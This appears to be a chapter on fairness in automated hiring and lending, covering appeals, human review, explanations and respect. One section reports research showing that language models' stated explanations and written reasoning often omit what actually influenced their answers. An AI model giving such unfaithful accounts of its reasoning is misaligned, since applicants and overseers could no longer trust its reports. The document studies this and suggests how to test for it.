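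Thibaut and Walker thought people want process control because it helps them get a better result. On this account, a say is useful for correcting errors. Ana, for example, could tell the lender that the debt on her file belongs to someone else. In the 1980s, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed instead that people take a hearing as a sign that they have standing in the group and that those in charge respect them. If so, a hearing could be worth having even if it doesn't change the decision.

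In an experiment published in 1990 by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their views before the target was fixed, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late still rated the procedure as fairer than those who had no say, which is hard to explain if people care only about influence. Those who spoke in time rated it fairer still, so influence seems to matter too. Bies reports in *Beyond 'Voice'* that a justification from the decision-maker can also raise fairness ratings, independently of voice.

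The experiment should worry anyone who wants to use ratings to design a procedure. People liked the late hearing better than no hearing, even though it was designed to have no effect on the decision. A lender could probably get some of the same improvement in ratings by adding a comment box and ignoring the comments, at least until applicants found out.

### What job seekers chose

If people value an appeal because it corrects errors, they should value it more when the software makes more errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this prediction with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each respondent saw eight pairs of invented hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by.

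The researchers varied six features of the systems at random and independently of one another. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The other four features were each either present or absent: a meaningful explanation, an opt-out (a human evaluation from the start), an appeal (a human review after rejection) and an independent audit for bias.

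The middle column below shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people chose a system. The last column shows how much that effect changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval.

| Feature | Added to chance of choice | Change as errors rise |
|---|---|---|
| Any human involvement, compared with AI alone | 27.2 | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) |
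| Appeal | 15.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to +2.2) |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | +0.5 (−1.6 to +2.6) |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 (−1.1 to +3.0) |
| Bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 (−0.9 to +3.2) |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 | |

These job seekers valued bringing in a human about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. They valued the audit least, perhaps because it gives an individual applicant nothing to use.

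The appeal had almost the same value at every error rate. A study can miss a change because its data are too noisy, so Wang and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they defined a negligible change as less than 5 points in either direction. A feature passed if its whole 90 per cent interval lay between −5 and +5. The appeal, the opt-out and the audit passed, as did explanation in a separate analysis. The appeal and the opt-out would also have passed with a limit of 3 points.

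Human involvement was worth 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest. If people valued it because it corrects errors, its value should have risen with the error rate. The decline was not significant in an alternative statistical model, and Wang and colleagues don't conclude that people value a human less when software errs more.

The value of an appeal rose by only 0.1 points when the error rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent, which by a rough calculation is far less than the error-correction account implies. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections was worth about 1.4 points of choice (28.5 ÷ 20). If respondents expected an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, it would save 5 qualified applicants in 100 at the lower error rate and 15 in 100 at the higher one, so its value should rise from about 7 points to about 21. Even if they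 expected it to reverse only one wrongful rejection in five, its value should rise by nearly 6 points.

This does not establish that people value appeals as a sign of respect. Wang and colleagues mention two other explanations. Respondents may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that makes so many mistakes, or they may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate. A third, simpler explanation is that people choosing between two columns of features count the attractive ones and don't work out how one affects another. Judging by what the researchers paid them, respondents spent about five minutes on the whole survey. Anyone who chose this way would give the appeal the same value regardless of the other features, even if they cared only about getting errors corrected.

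One result does suggest that respondents weren't calculating. They preferred having AI screen applicants and a human decide among the rest to AI alone by 25.7 points, almost as much as they preferred having AI only make suggestions (28.7 points). But with screening, the human never sees the applicants the AI rejects, which is what happened to Ben, who complains that nobody read his application. The 3-point preference for suggestions over screening stayed the same as the error rate rose. If respondents had been calculating, it should have grown, because a human who sees every application can catch more mistakes when there are more to catch.

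The study has other limits, most of them stated in the paper. The choices were hypothetical, and respondents could not turn down both systems. They came from an online panel, so they don't represent all job seekers. The descriptions didn't indicate how good an appeal or explanation was, and no feature appeared to have a drawback, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. Nobody in the study had just been rejected for a job by one of these systems, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld's earlier review found that procedures matter most to people who get a bad outcome.

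Applicants may also put up with a procedure they object to. On a five-point scale, respondents' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief that these employers have the right to decide this way averaged 2.85. An employer therefore can't tell from the number of applications it receives whether people accept its methods.

### Reduced to a number

Google's engineers once rejected a proposal to use algorithms in hiring and promotion, although managers could show that the method was efficient and no less accurate. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) argue that reactions like this arise because people expect software to turn their qualities into numbers and consider each number out of context. People therefore think software decides on worse information than a manager would, even when the decision is identical.

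In the first of their five studies, 199 American adults read about a company that promoted or laid off half its workforce. On a seven-point scale, they rated the decision's fairness at 4.92 if managers had made it and 4.21 if an algorithm had. They believed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (7.5 against 6.0 on average) but gave less consideration to qualities such as leadership and attitude. The difference in fairness was much smaller in a field experiment with 1,654 employees of a university, who read about a possible new process for deciding promotions and pay. They rated the process at 3.52 if a human team made the decisions and 3.35 if an algorithm did. The difference was slightly larger between a process that emphasised measurable factors, such as hours worked (3.30), and one that emphasised qualities such as leadership (3.58). So people also object to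 a human team that judges staff mainly by measurable factors.

In another of the studies, students read about a performance review in which employees record a video to describe their difficulties and put their sales figures in context. Either a manager or an algorithm then assesses the video along with the figures. The students still rated the algorithm as less fair (3.87 against 4.35 for the manager), and agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like this evaluation process would just reduce me to a number". They apparently thought that the chance to speak was worth less when no person assessed the video.

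These studies were done before language models became common, and Newman and colleagues thought reactions might change as people got used to algorithms. Experience made little difference in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The three-quarters of respondents who said AI had evaluated them before preferred a human by 26.9 points, compared with 28.2 points among the others.

### A human who decides and a human who checks

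Having someone review an algorithm's decisions may do little to change how people view the process. Newman and colleagues tested two ways of combining human judgment with an algorithm to set a company's yearly bonuses. When the algorithm set the bonuses and the human resources team could adjust them by up to 10 per cent, people viewed the process much as they viewed an algorithm acting alone. They viewed it much like a purely human decision when the team decided and could consult an algorithm.

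*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in lending. The 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant who had been refused a bank loan for a house or a holiday. In some versions, a bank employee checked the case whenever the algorithm's confidence was low, and in others the process was fully automatic. Kim either had no appeal, could object and give the same system more information, or could ask a new human reviewer to decide again using the existing information. Kim received an explanation in only some versions.

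Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the procedure was. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight made no difference than if it did. Both kinds of appeal raised the fairness ratings by similar amounts, but people still didn't think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to add information and −0.65 with a new human reviewer. Their ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome were also below zero in every version.

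This differs from the large effect of human involvement on job seekers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the human's role explains the difference, since their systems specified who decides, whereas Yurrita and colleagues' bank employee only supervised. The method probably matters too, because people who compare two systems side by side notice that one has a human, and people who read about a single bank have nothing to compare it with.

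Participants' comments in the loan study were also mixed. Seventy-five of the 267 wanted more human involvement, but 47 pointed out that software is fast, and 39 thought it would get rid of human bias. In a 2022 study by Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, refused borrowers gave more weight to the type of review and how long it took than to who the reviewer was.

People may also prefer human reviewers because they expect to influence them more easily, as Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. This fits Thibaut and Walker's account better than Lind and Tyler's. It also complicates the moral question, because a reviewer who is easy to influence helps persuasive applicants and may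 harm everyone else. If Ana gets a loan because she is charming on the telephone, a shy driver with the same accounts who is refused one has grounds to complain.

### Is anyone owed a human decision?

People may prefer a human decision-maker without being owed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main arguments that fairness sometimes requires one. Eggert argues that machines are not bound by moral duties and lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. A recruiter who hears that Ben spent the year nursing his father can see why it would be wrong to hold that year against him. Software can give this fact a weight but, on this view, can't recognise it as a reason.

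A defender of automation can reply that an employer using a program still has moral duties and is responsible for the results, as it would be for those of a badly written form. Employing people also does not guarantee receptiveness. A clerk told to refuse everyone below 600 may understand that Ana's case is sad and still be unable to do anything about it. Eggert's point is strongest for cases that the firm did not foresee when it wrote its rules. It seems to support giving someone the power to intervene in such cases, which is a much weaker requirement than having a person make every decision.

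Danielle Citron argues that some decisions require giving people a chance to challenge the result and be heard, and that automation can take that chance away. She was writing about government agencies. A private lender usually has weaker obligations because Ana can go elsewhere, although that matters less if every lender relies on the same file. Citron and Ryan Calo have also argued that when an agency hands a decision to software, it may undermine the reason it was given that decision, which was its officials' expertise. The Encyclopedia responds that more accurate software might supply the expertise. This second argument has little bearing on Ana, because banks don't lend on the basis that someone delegated the task to them for their expertise.

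Software can meet the demand to be heard more easily than the demand for moral receptiveness. If Ben explains his absence and a program then correctly stops counting it against him, his explanation has had the effect it should have with a recruiter. It is more doubtful whether he has been heard in Lind and Tyler's sense, because that depends on whether a machine can show respect.

### What human reviewers do to decisions

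Some scholars, including Orly Lobel and Cass Sunstein, argue that algorithms can make decisions fairer by reducing bias. Some judges overrode bail recommendations more harshly for Black defendants, so human discretion may soften a harsh system only for some people.

Reviewers may also do too little. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) looked at 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and objects that they assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first, has a long queue of cases and must justify any departure from the recommendation has good reason to agree with it. When people do intervene, they can make decisions worse. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) found that putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use an automated system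 but reduced the accuracy of its decisions.

The evidence from lending is more favourable to human review. *Second Opinions* examines the American online lender LendingClub, which had a person review the algorithm's decision for some borrowers, chosen at random. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles, those who went through human review paid significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments contained information about later defaults that the algorithm had missed. Human review can therefore improve the assessment and still leave the applicant with a more expensive loan.

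Human judgement may be most useful where the data are poor. *Rise of the Machines*, a study in which applications to a large American car lender were randomly assigned to software or human underwriters, cites earlier research that people can take in more nuanced information about borrowers with thin credit files. Credit scores serve these applicants worst. A lender with limited staff could send their applications to an underwriter and leave the easy cases to the software, although it would need to check that the underwriters were not adding their own prejudices.

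### What a real appeal needs

Offering appeals costs less than having a person decide every case, and the surveys suggest that applicants value them. But many companies could offer appeals that have almost no chance of changing a decision. In *Pursuit*, the University of Melbourne's magazine, Lyons, Velloso and Miller say the basic difficulty is that it is often unclear what a person may contest. They ask on what grounds anyone can object if an algorithm did exactly what its designers programmed it to do. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) questions whether review processes designed for human errors suit algorithmic decisions. A second official may notice something the first one missed, whereas running the same program again on the same data will usually produce the same result.

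Something therefore has to change between the decision and the review, and what has to change depends on the complaint. In the loan study, Ana needs to add proof that the debt isn't hers. A new human reviewer who can see only the existing file will find the same debt there and may well refuse her again. Ben needs a reviewer who can decide that his gap should not count, because explaining why he was away makes no difference if the software marks down every gap by the same amount.

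Applicants also have to know what to object to. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that for this people need both an explanation of the outcome and the reasons behind the system's design and use. Without those reasons, Ben could dispute a fact on his CV but not the employer's decision to count career gaps at all.

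The reviewer needs the authority to overturn the result and enough time to read the case. It would help if the reviewer formed a view before seeing the software's recommendation, and if the firm recorded how often reviews change the result. A reversal rate near zero could mean that the software makes few mistakes or that the reviewers defer to it, so someone outside the review team should re-examine a sample of the refusals. Independence is hard to arrange inside a firm because the reviewer works for the organisation that made the decision. Reviews also need to be quick, because if the employer takes two months to accept Ben's objection, someone else will already have the job of running the warehouse.

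Even a good appeal process helps only the people who use it. In the earlier pool of 1,000 loan applicants, the software refused 250 people, of whom 100 would have repaid and 150 would have defaulted. Suppose one in five people in each group appeals, and the reviewer judges four in five cases correctly. The reviewer then approves 16 of the 20 reliable applicants who appeal and 6 of the 30 who would default. The other 84 reliable applicants still have no loan. If the reviewer instead confirmed nine in ten refusals without much thought, only 2 reliable applicants would get a loan.

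The fifth who appeal are also unlikely to be a random sample. Someone who works two jobs, or who assumes that the computer must be right, may have a stronger case but never appeal. A firm that learns of a fault from one appeal should therefore look for other people the fault affected. If Ben's reviewer finds that the software wrongly marks applicants down for career gaps, the employer should re-rank every applicant with a gap, including those who never complained.

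## Can an automated decision be explained well enough to be fair?

Ben can't make much of an appeal without knowing why the employer rejected him, and in its letter the employer told him only that other candidates were a closer match. Informational fairness requires honest, adequate and timely reasons. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, count information as adequate if it is thorough, reasonable and tailored to the person, and lets them understand the process and judge its fairness.

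A letter can meet some of these requirements and miss others. A forty-page description of the scoring model would be thorough, but Ana couldn't use it. A clear reason is too late if it arrives after she has sold the van. A short, friendly letter that gives her income as the reason is dishonest if the software refused her because of her debts.

An honest explanation can also make a decision seem less fair. In a hiring experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants rated a decision as more unfair when the explanation was discriminatory than when it cited the applicant's experience or when there was no explanation. The discriminatory explanation served informational fairness by exposing an unfair procedure.

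### A pay cut explained well and badly

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied how explanations affect behaviour as well as opinions. After losing two large contracts, an American manufacturer cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one, chosen at random, the company's president held a meeting of about 90 minutes, showed cash-flow charts, expressed regret and answered questions for an hour. At the other, a vice-president spoke for about 15 minutes, mentioned the lost contracts and offered to take one or two questions before catching a plane. A third plant had no pay cut.

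| During the ten weeks | Full explanation | Brief explanation | No pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock missing without a known cause | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Rating of own pay's fairness (20 to 90) | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |

Greenberg measured theft by the amount of missing stock. The two groups lost the same share of their pay, but those who heard the full explanation considered their pay about as fair as workers who had lost nothing considered theirs.

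The study can't show how much of this was due to information. The full explanation was also warmer and longer, and came from a more senior person, so it combined informational with interpersonal fairness. Only two plants had a pay cut, and they may have differed in ways nobody measured. In a later laboratory experiment with underpaid students, Greenberg varied information and sensitivity separately and found that each reduced theft. A lender's software could easily give Ana the information, but an automatic letter wouldn't let her ask questions, as the president let employees do for an hour.

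### Ana's score, explained four ways

Suppose Ana tries a second lender, which approves anyone who scores at least 500 on a simple formula:

score = 300 + 10 × income in £ thousands − 20 × missed payments − 2 × debt in £ hundreds

Ana earns £26,000 and has missed one payment, and her file shows a debt of £3,000. Her score is 300 + 260 − 20 − 60 = 480, so the lender refuses her. Binns and colleagues compared four styles of explanation, which might read as follows in her case.

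| Style | What the lender could write |
|---|---|
| Input influence | "Your income added 260 points. One missed payment took off 20, and your debt of £3,000 took off 60." |
| Sensitivity, or counterfactual | "We would have approved you with £2,000 more income, with £1,000 less debt, or without the missed payment." |
| Case-based | "A past customer, Carol, earned £27,000, had missed one payment and owed £3,200. She defaulted." |
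| Demographic | "We refuse 40 per cent of self-employed drivers." |

The first style is best for finding mistakes. Suppose £1,000 of the £3,000 is the stranger's debt. Ana knows she owes £2,000, so she will notice the wrong figure, and correcting it would raise her score to 500. The counterfactual about debt is also true, but it doesn't state how much the lender thinks she owes, so she could spend a year paying off £1,000 of her own debt when she only needed to get her file corrected.

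The last two explanations may be accurate without giving the lender's reason. Carol's record is at most one of thousands used to set the weights, and the lender could have chosen as its example a customer with the same finances who repaid. The formula doesn't include Ana's occupation, so the refusal rate for drivers had no effect on her score.

### Which changes can Ana make?

Each of the three counterfactual changes is worth exactly 20 points, but a counterfactual offers Ana recourse only if she can make the change. She can't undo a missed payment, though it may eventually drop off her file. Earning £2,000 more may be impossible until she has a better van. But if she can save £100 a month, she could reduce her debt by £1,000 in ten months.

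There are also combinations, such as £1,000 more income with £500 less debt. The lender has to choose which changes to mention. The refusal seems to be Ana's own fault if the lender mentions only the missed payment, but bad luck if it mentions only her income. It would be better for the lender to ask Ana what she could change and then work out the easiest way for her to get approved.

Recourse can also expire. If the lender raises its cut-off to 510 while Ana is paying off her debt, she will return with a score of 500 and be refused again. The lender could prevent this by promising to honour the old terms for a year, though it would then make a few loans that its new policy would reject. Without such a promise, its advice to Ana only describes a rule that it may change next month.

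*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) examines a different kind of feedback, which tells people what would not have helped. The lender might write that it would have refused Ana even if she had earned £27,500, since her score would still have been only 495. Participants in the study chose the more useful of two pieces of feedback for each of 32 loan applications, and they preferred elaborated explanations of this kind. Such feedback could keep Ana from working extra shifts that would leave her just short, although she would still need to know what would be enough.

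### How people respond to explanations

Binns and colleagues first interviewed 19 people, who thought aloud about invented cases such as loans, promotions and car insurance. Some were happy to accept a refusal if the explanation showed a reasonable way to avoid it. One approved of a lender that turned a man down but told him how much more income he would have needed. Demographic explanations were bad at showing this, and one interviewee complained, "That gives you nothing, no information you can do anything with". Others objected to case-based explanations because one customer's failure doesn't show that a similar customer will fail.

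The researchers then ran two online studies. The first split 325 people into five groups. Four groups each saw a single style of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw none. The style had little effect on how fair participants thought the decisions were. In the second study, 65 people saw the same applicant refused by four companies, each using a different style. This time the style mattered, and case-based explanations got the worst ratings, especially compared with counterfactual ones.

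Binns and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see the same style of explanation get used to it and pay more attention to the applicant's circumstances. The case descriptions also listed the same inputs whichever style people saw, and people may have firm views about those inputs however a company explains its decision. Comparing several explanations for one applicant makes the differences between them easier to notice.

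Ana normally receives one letter from one lender, so the first study is closer to her situation. But its result shouldn't reassure a lender that uses poor explanations. Ana may rate a case-based letter as highly as she would a counterfactual one because she has never compared the two, but only the counterfactual tells her what would change the decision. The studies also used invented refusals and explanations, so participants didn't have to act on what they read.

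Explanations can help people find different kinds of unfairness. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) tested four styles of explanation with more than 160 online workers and found that the best style for exposing a fault in the whole model may not be the best for exposing unequal treatment in a particular case. For example, a full list of weights could reveal that a lender penalises certain postcodes, while a counterfactual could show an applicant that a different postcode would have changed her result.

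Later experiments tested whether more information is better. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) trained a model on real home-loan applications and asked 58 people about applicants it had refused. Everyone saw the applicant's details. Some also saw the factors ranked by importance, and others saw that ranking and three counterfactuals.

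| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Details only | With ranking | With ranking and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 3.17 | 3.87 | 4.12 |
| Informational fairness | 2.79 | 3.33 | 3.92 |
| Procedural fairness | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.91 |

The researchers urged great caution about the numbers from this small pilot. Their main study, *There Is Not Enough Information*, also found that the amount of information affected perceived informational fairness. Participants wanted the explanations to be consistent with one another and to recommend things a person could do. They also wanted to know whether a factor always pushes the result in the same direction. Ana's formula shows that more income always helps, but in a complex model extra income might help some applicants and hurt others.

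In both studies, the ratings also depended on how much people thought they knew about AI. In the pilot, those who reported more knowledge tended to rate informational fairness higher (a correlation of .52). An explanation that satisfies them may therefore leave other applicants confused, so a lender should test its letters on people like its customers.

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which explanations significantly narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. Ratings of perceived fairness cannot establish that an explanation is true, and people may feel well informed by a false one.

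### When the stated reason is not the real one

Even with a formula as simple as Ana's, the question of what counted most against her can have two correct answers, because an input-influence explanation needs a starting point for comparison. Measured from zero, her debt lowered her score by 60 points and her missed payment by 20, while her income raised it. The lender could instead compare her with a typical successful applicant who earns £30,000, has missed no payments and owes £2,000. That applicant scores 560, 80 more than Ana. Her lower income accounts for 40 of those points, and her debt and missed payment for 20 each, so in this comparison her income counted most against her.

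Both calculations are correct, so a lender should state which comparison it is making. The problem is worse in a complex model, where the effect of one input may depend on all the others. Methods for estimating each input's influence divide these joint effects differently, so they can rank different inputs as the most important.

Another technique is to train a simpler model to imitate the complex one and use the simple model's rules as the explanation. If the two models give the same result for 950 of 1,000 applicants, the rules would explain the opposite of the lender's decision for the other 50. Even when the results match, the reasons can differ. If people in Ana's area tend to earn less, the complex model might reject her based on her postcode while the simple one rejects her based on her income.

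*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are so different. This seems too pessimistic about counterfactuals. To check that £1,000 less debt would have been enough for approval, the lender only has to change that figure and rerun the model, however complex it is. The resulting explanation is true, though far from a complete account of how the model behaves.

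A lender can mislead people with true statements. Suppose its formula starts at 320 points instead of 300 but takes off 20 for anyone in Ana's postcode. She still scores 480, and all three counterfactuals in her letter are still correct. But the letter leaves out a fourth, that the lender would have approved her if she had lived in a different postcode. Researchers call it "fairwashing" when a firm uses explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

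A firm can also fairwash by manipulating the results of an explanation method. Many popular methods explain a decision by making small changes to the applicant's data and recording how the model's output changes. In 2020, Dylan Slack and his co-authors showed that a firm can train a program to recognise these altered applications, which often look unlike real ones. The firm can then use a discriminatory model for real applications and a harmless one for altered ones, so the explanation mentions only harmless inputs. An outside auditor could catch this by comparing outcomes for real applicants, but Ana couldn't detect it from her letter.

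### Asking a language model for its reasons

If the employer uses a language model to rank CVs, it can ask the model why Ben ranked so low and get a fluent paragraph in seconds. But that paragraph is more output from the model, and it may not describe how the model produced the ranking. In 2023, Miles Turpin and his co-authors gave language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, including when A was wrong, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

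Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two such models by adding hints to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in the written reasoning less than half the time. Later models may do better, but an employer would need to test the one it uses.

Suppose the model's explanation is that Ben has no experience of stock control. The employer can make one copy of his CV with that experience added and another with the career gap removed, then run all three versions through the model 100 times each, because the rankings vary between runs. If the original makes the shortlist 5 times, the copy with stock control 8 times and the copy without the gap 60 times, the explanation is wrong. The employer should tell Ben about the gap or, better, stop using a ranking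 that depends on it.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Firms have two common objections to giving detailed reasons. One is that applicants will game the system, a concern one of Binns and colleagues' interviewees also raised. Ana could raise her score to 500 by moving £1,000 of debt to a cousin who doesn't report to credit agencies, but she would owe as much as before. Ben could fill his CV with words copied from the job advertisement.

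The objection that applicants will game disclosed criteria is weaker when meeting the criteria is part of being reliable or competent. Someone who raises their credit score by paying every bill on time has become a better customer. If disclosing criteria would make them useless, a firm should ask whether they were good criteria, though it may still have reason to keep a few fraud checks secret.

The other objection is that explanations give away trade secrets. Ana's three counterfactuals show that one missed payment counts as much as £1,000 of debt or £2,000 of income, so a competitor could work out the relative weights from a single letter. Copying a complex model would take far more letters. The lender could also show the full model only to an auditor and still give Ana the facts and reasons that affected her. European judges faced a similar conflict in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

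### Does Ana have a right to an explanation?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends such a right in *The Right to Explanation*. Her argument starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to influence the rules, adapt their behaviour to them and get mistakes corrected.

1. A right is justified if it protects an important and widespread interest from a serious threat, is necessary for doing so, and has a tolerable cost.
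2. Informed self-advocacy is important in hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, because without it those institutions are neither fair nor legitimate.
3. Secret or incomprehensible rules threaten this interest, whether software or officials apply them.
4. People need explanations to protect it, because other evidence is often not enough.
5. Institutions can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.
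6. People subject to these institutions therefore have a right to an explanation.

Vredenburgh supports the fourth step with the case of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't know what to make of a red score. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

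Vredenburgh wants institutions to explain their general rules, the reasons for those rules, and what people can usually do to meet them. Institutions wouldn't have to reconstruct every decision in detail. She also wants people to have access to free experts. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" but no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

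Knowing the general rule behind a decision is sometimes enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used software that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they rightly claimed benefits. Once people knew the method, they could see why their debt notices were wrong.

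In Ana's case, the lender's rule may be reasonable, but her file contains a mistake. She needs to know what data the lender used about her, which a summary of the rules would not include. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations where credit is especially important to people's lives, and I think the right to an explanation does little for borrowers without them. Vredenburgh also thinks a single employer's rejection usually matters less than a refusal of credit. On her view, Ana therefore has a stronger claim than Ben to an explanation of her particular case, unless there are signs that the employer discriminates.

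Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider the usual versions of this right unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to achieve what their supporters want. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

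An audit might protect Ben better than a letter if the employer's software discriminates, since one applicant can't see the pattern in thousands of rejections. But the point about rarity isn't convincing for credit files, because the US Federal Trade Commission found too many mistakes in them. Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that Ana needs only a right to see her file. That would be enough if she knew which file to check and recognised the mistake, but an explanation would tell her that the debt had affected this decision and was worth disputing.

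Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that informed self-advocacy can't support a general right to detailed explanations, although legality, fairness or trust may require them in particular cases. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and checkable. They argue that demanding such explanations makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. A good recruiter may recognise a promising supervisor without being able to list the signs, and might choose worse if she had to follow a list.

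This objection seems stronger for hiring than for lending. A lender knows in advance that it is looking for people who will repay, and it can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a simpler model. Suppose that in the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, a model simple enough to explain approves 700 of the 800 who would repay, while a complex one approves 710 and makes no more bad loans. With the complex model, ten more people who would repay would get loans, but the 240 people it refused might never get an explanation they could trust. If the difference were 70 loans instead of ten, I would find it much harder to defend the simple model.

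A firm may be able to avoid the choice by using the complex model for a smaller part of the work. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that even important decisions can involve opaque AI if it supports the people making them and doesn't largely replace them. The lender could use the complex model to pick out refusals that deserve a second look, and have an underwriter decide those cases for reasons she can state and Ana can check. It would not be enough for the underwriter to simply approve the model's answers, because the reasons in her letters would then be guesses about why the model had refused.

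## Can a machine treat an applicant with respect?

A lender can explain a decision fully and still insult the applicant. It could send Ana every counterfactual she needs and print an advertisement for a more expensive loan underneath. That would be a failure of interactional fairness, a notion Bies and Moag developed by studying recruitment. They proposed four criteria for how recruiters should treat candidates.

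| Criterion | A recruiter breaks it by | An automated process breaks it when |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Saying the job is still open after someone else has got it | A message promises that "our team will review your application" and nobody will |
| Respect | Being rude, or taking phone calls during the interview | A chatbot cuts Ben off in the middle of an answer |
| Propriety of questions | Asking a woman whether she plans to have children | A form won't let Ben continue until he gives his marital status |
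| Justification | Refusing to give a reason | The rejection letter contains no reason |

Truthfulness, propriety and justification mainly concern conduct. Anyone with a transcript and the facts can check whether a statement was true, a question was improper or a reason was missing. Lying also requires an intention to deceive, but that intention can be the employer's if the employer approved the message. Respect is partly conduct and partly attitude. A transcript would show whether a recruiter was polite to Ben, but she may be perfectly polite and still regard him as beneath her notice. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* describes respect in terms of how people regard one another and how this affects their behaviour.

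When Binns and colleagues adapted Colquitt's questionnaire to software, people in early tests struggled to interpret some items, particularly the interactional ones, partly because the cases were hypothetical and partly because the items were "too human-specific". The researchers left out the interactional items, so their ratings cover only the other three kinds of fairness. Some interviewees still criticised how the software treated people. One called it "rude". Another found it "impersonal" and remarked sarcastically, "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" A third doubted that such judgements make sense, since a computer just does what someone tells it to do.

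### The argument that software can only imitate respect

The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is a high opinion of someone's qualities, such as Ben's skill at running a shift. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. An employer may reject Ben because it has a low opinion of his skills, but it still owes him recognition respect.

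1. Treating someone with respect means acting as one does partly because one recognises that they are a person whose interests and claims count.
2. Recognising this means taking the person's standing as a reason, and not just behaving like someone who does.
3. Software can't take anything as a reason. It calculates a score, or produces words that its training has made likely.
4. Software can therefore imitate respect but can't show it.

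The third step resembles Eggert's claim that machines lack moral receptiveness. This is plainly true of the formula that gave Ana a score of 480, but less certain of a large language model, which can give good reasons for ignoring Ben's career gap. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system understands what it writes. An employer relying on its understanding would need more evidence than fluent sentences, because a system that imitated understanding well would produce those too.

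If the argument works, software can't disrespect Ben either, any more than bad weather can. His complaint that no human looked at his application would then have to be about someone other than the software.

### Whose respect is missing?

Any respect or disrespect most obviously comes from the employer. Steps can't disrespect wheelchair users, but a shop owner who could easily afford a ramp and doesn't build one shows how little those customers matter to him. Somebody at Ben's company decided how much work the application would require, how many applications a person would read and what the rejection would say. The company could have shown more respect by asking only for what it needed, telling applicants that a program would rank them, and sending rejections within days. Ana's lender could immediately show more respect by removing the advertisement.

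Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, judge algorithmic systems by what respect for people's autonomy requires. The question in their title is worth asking about Ben's application. He could probably endorse automatic screening if it saved thousands of applicants from waiting months for an answer. He seems to have little reason to endorse a process that takes up his evening and then rejects him for lacking a licence that the employer could have asked about on the first page.

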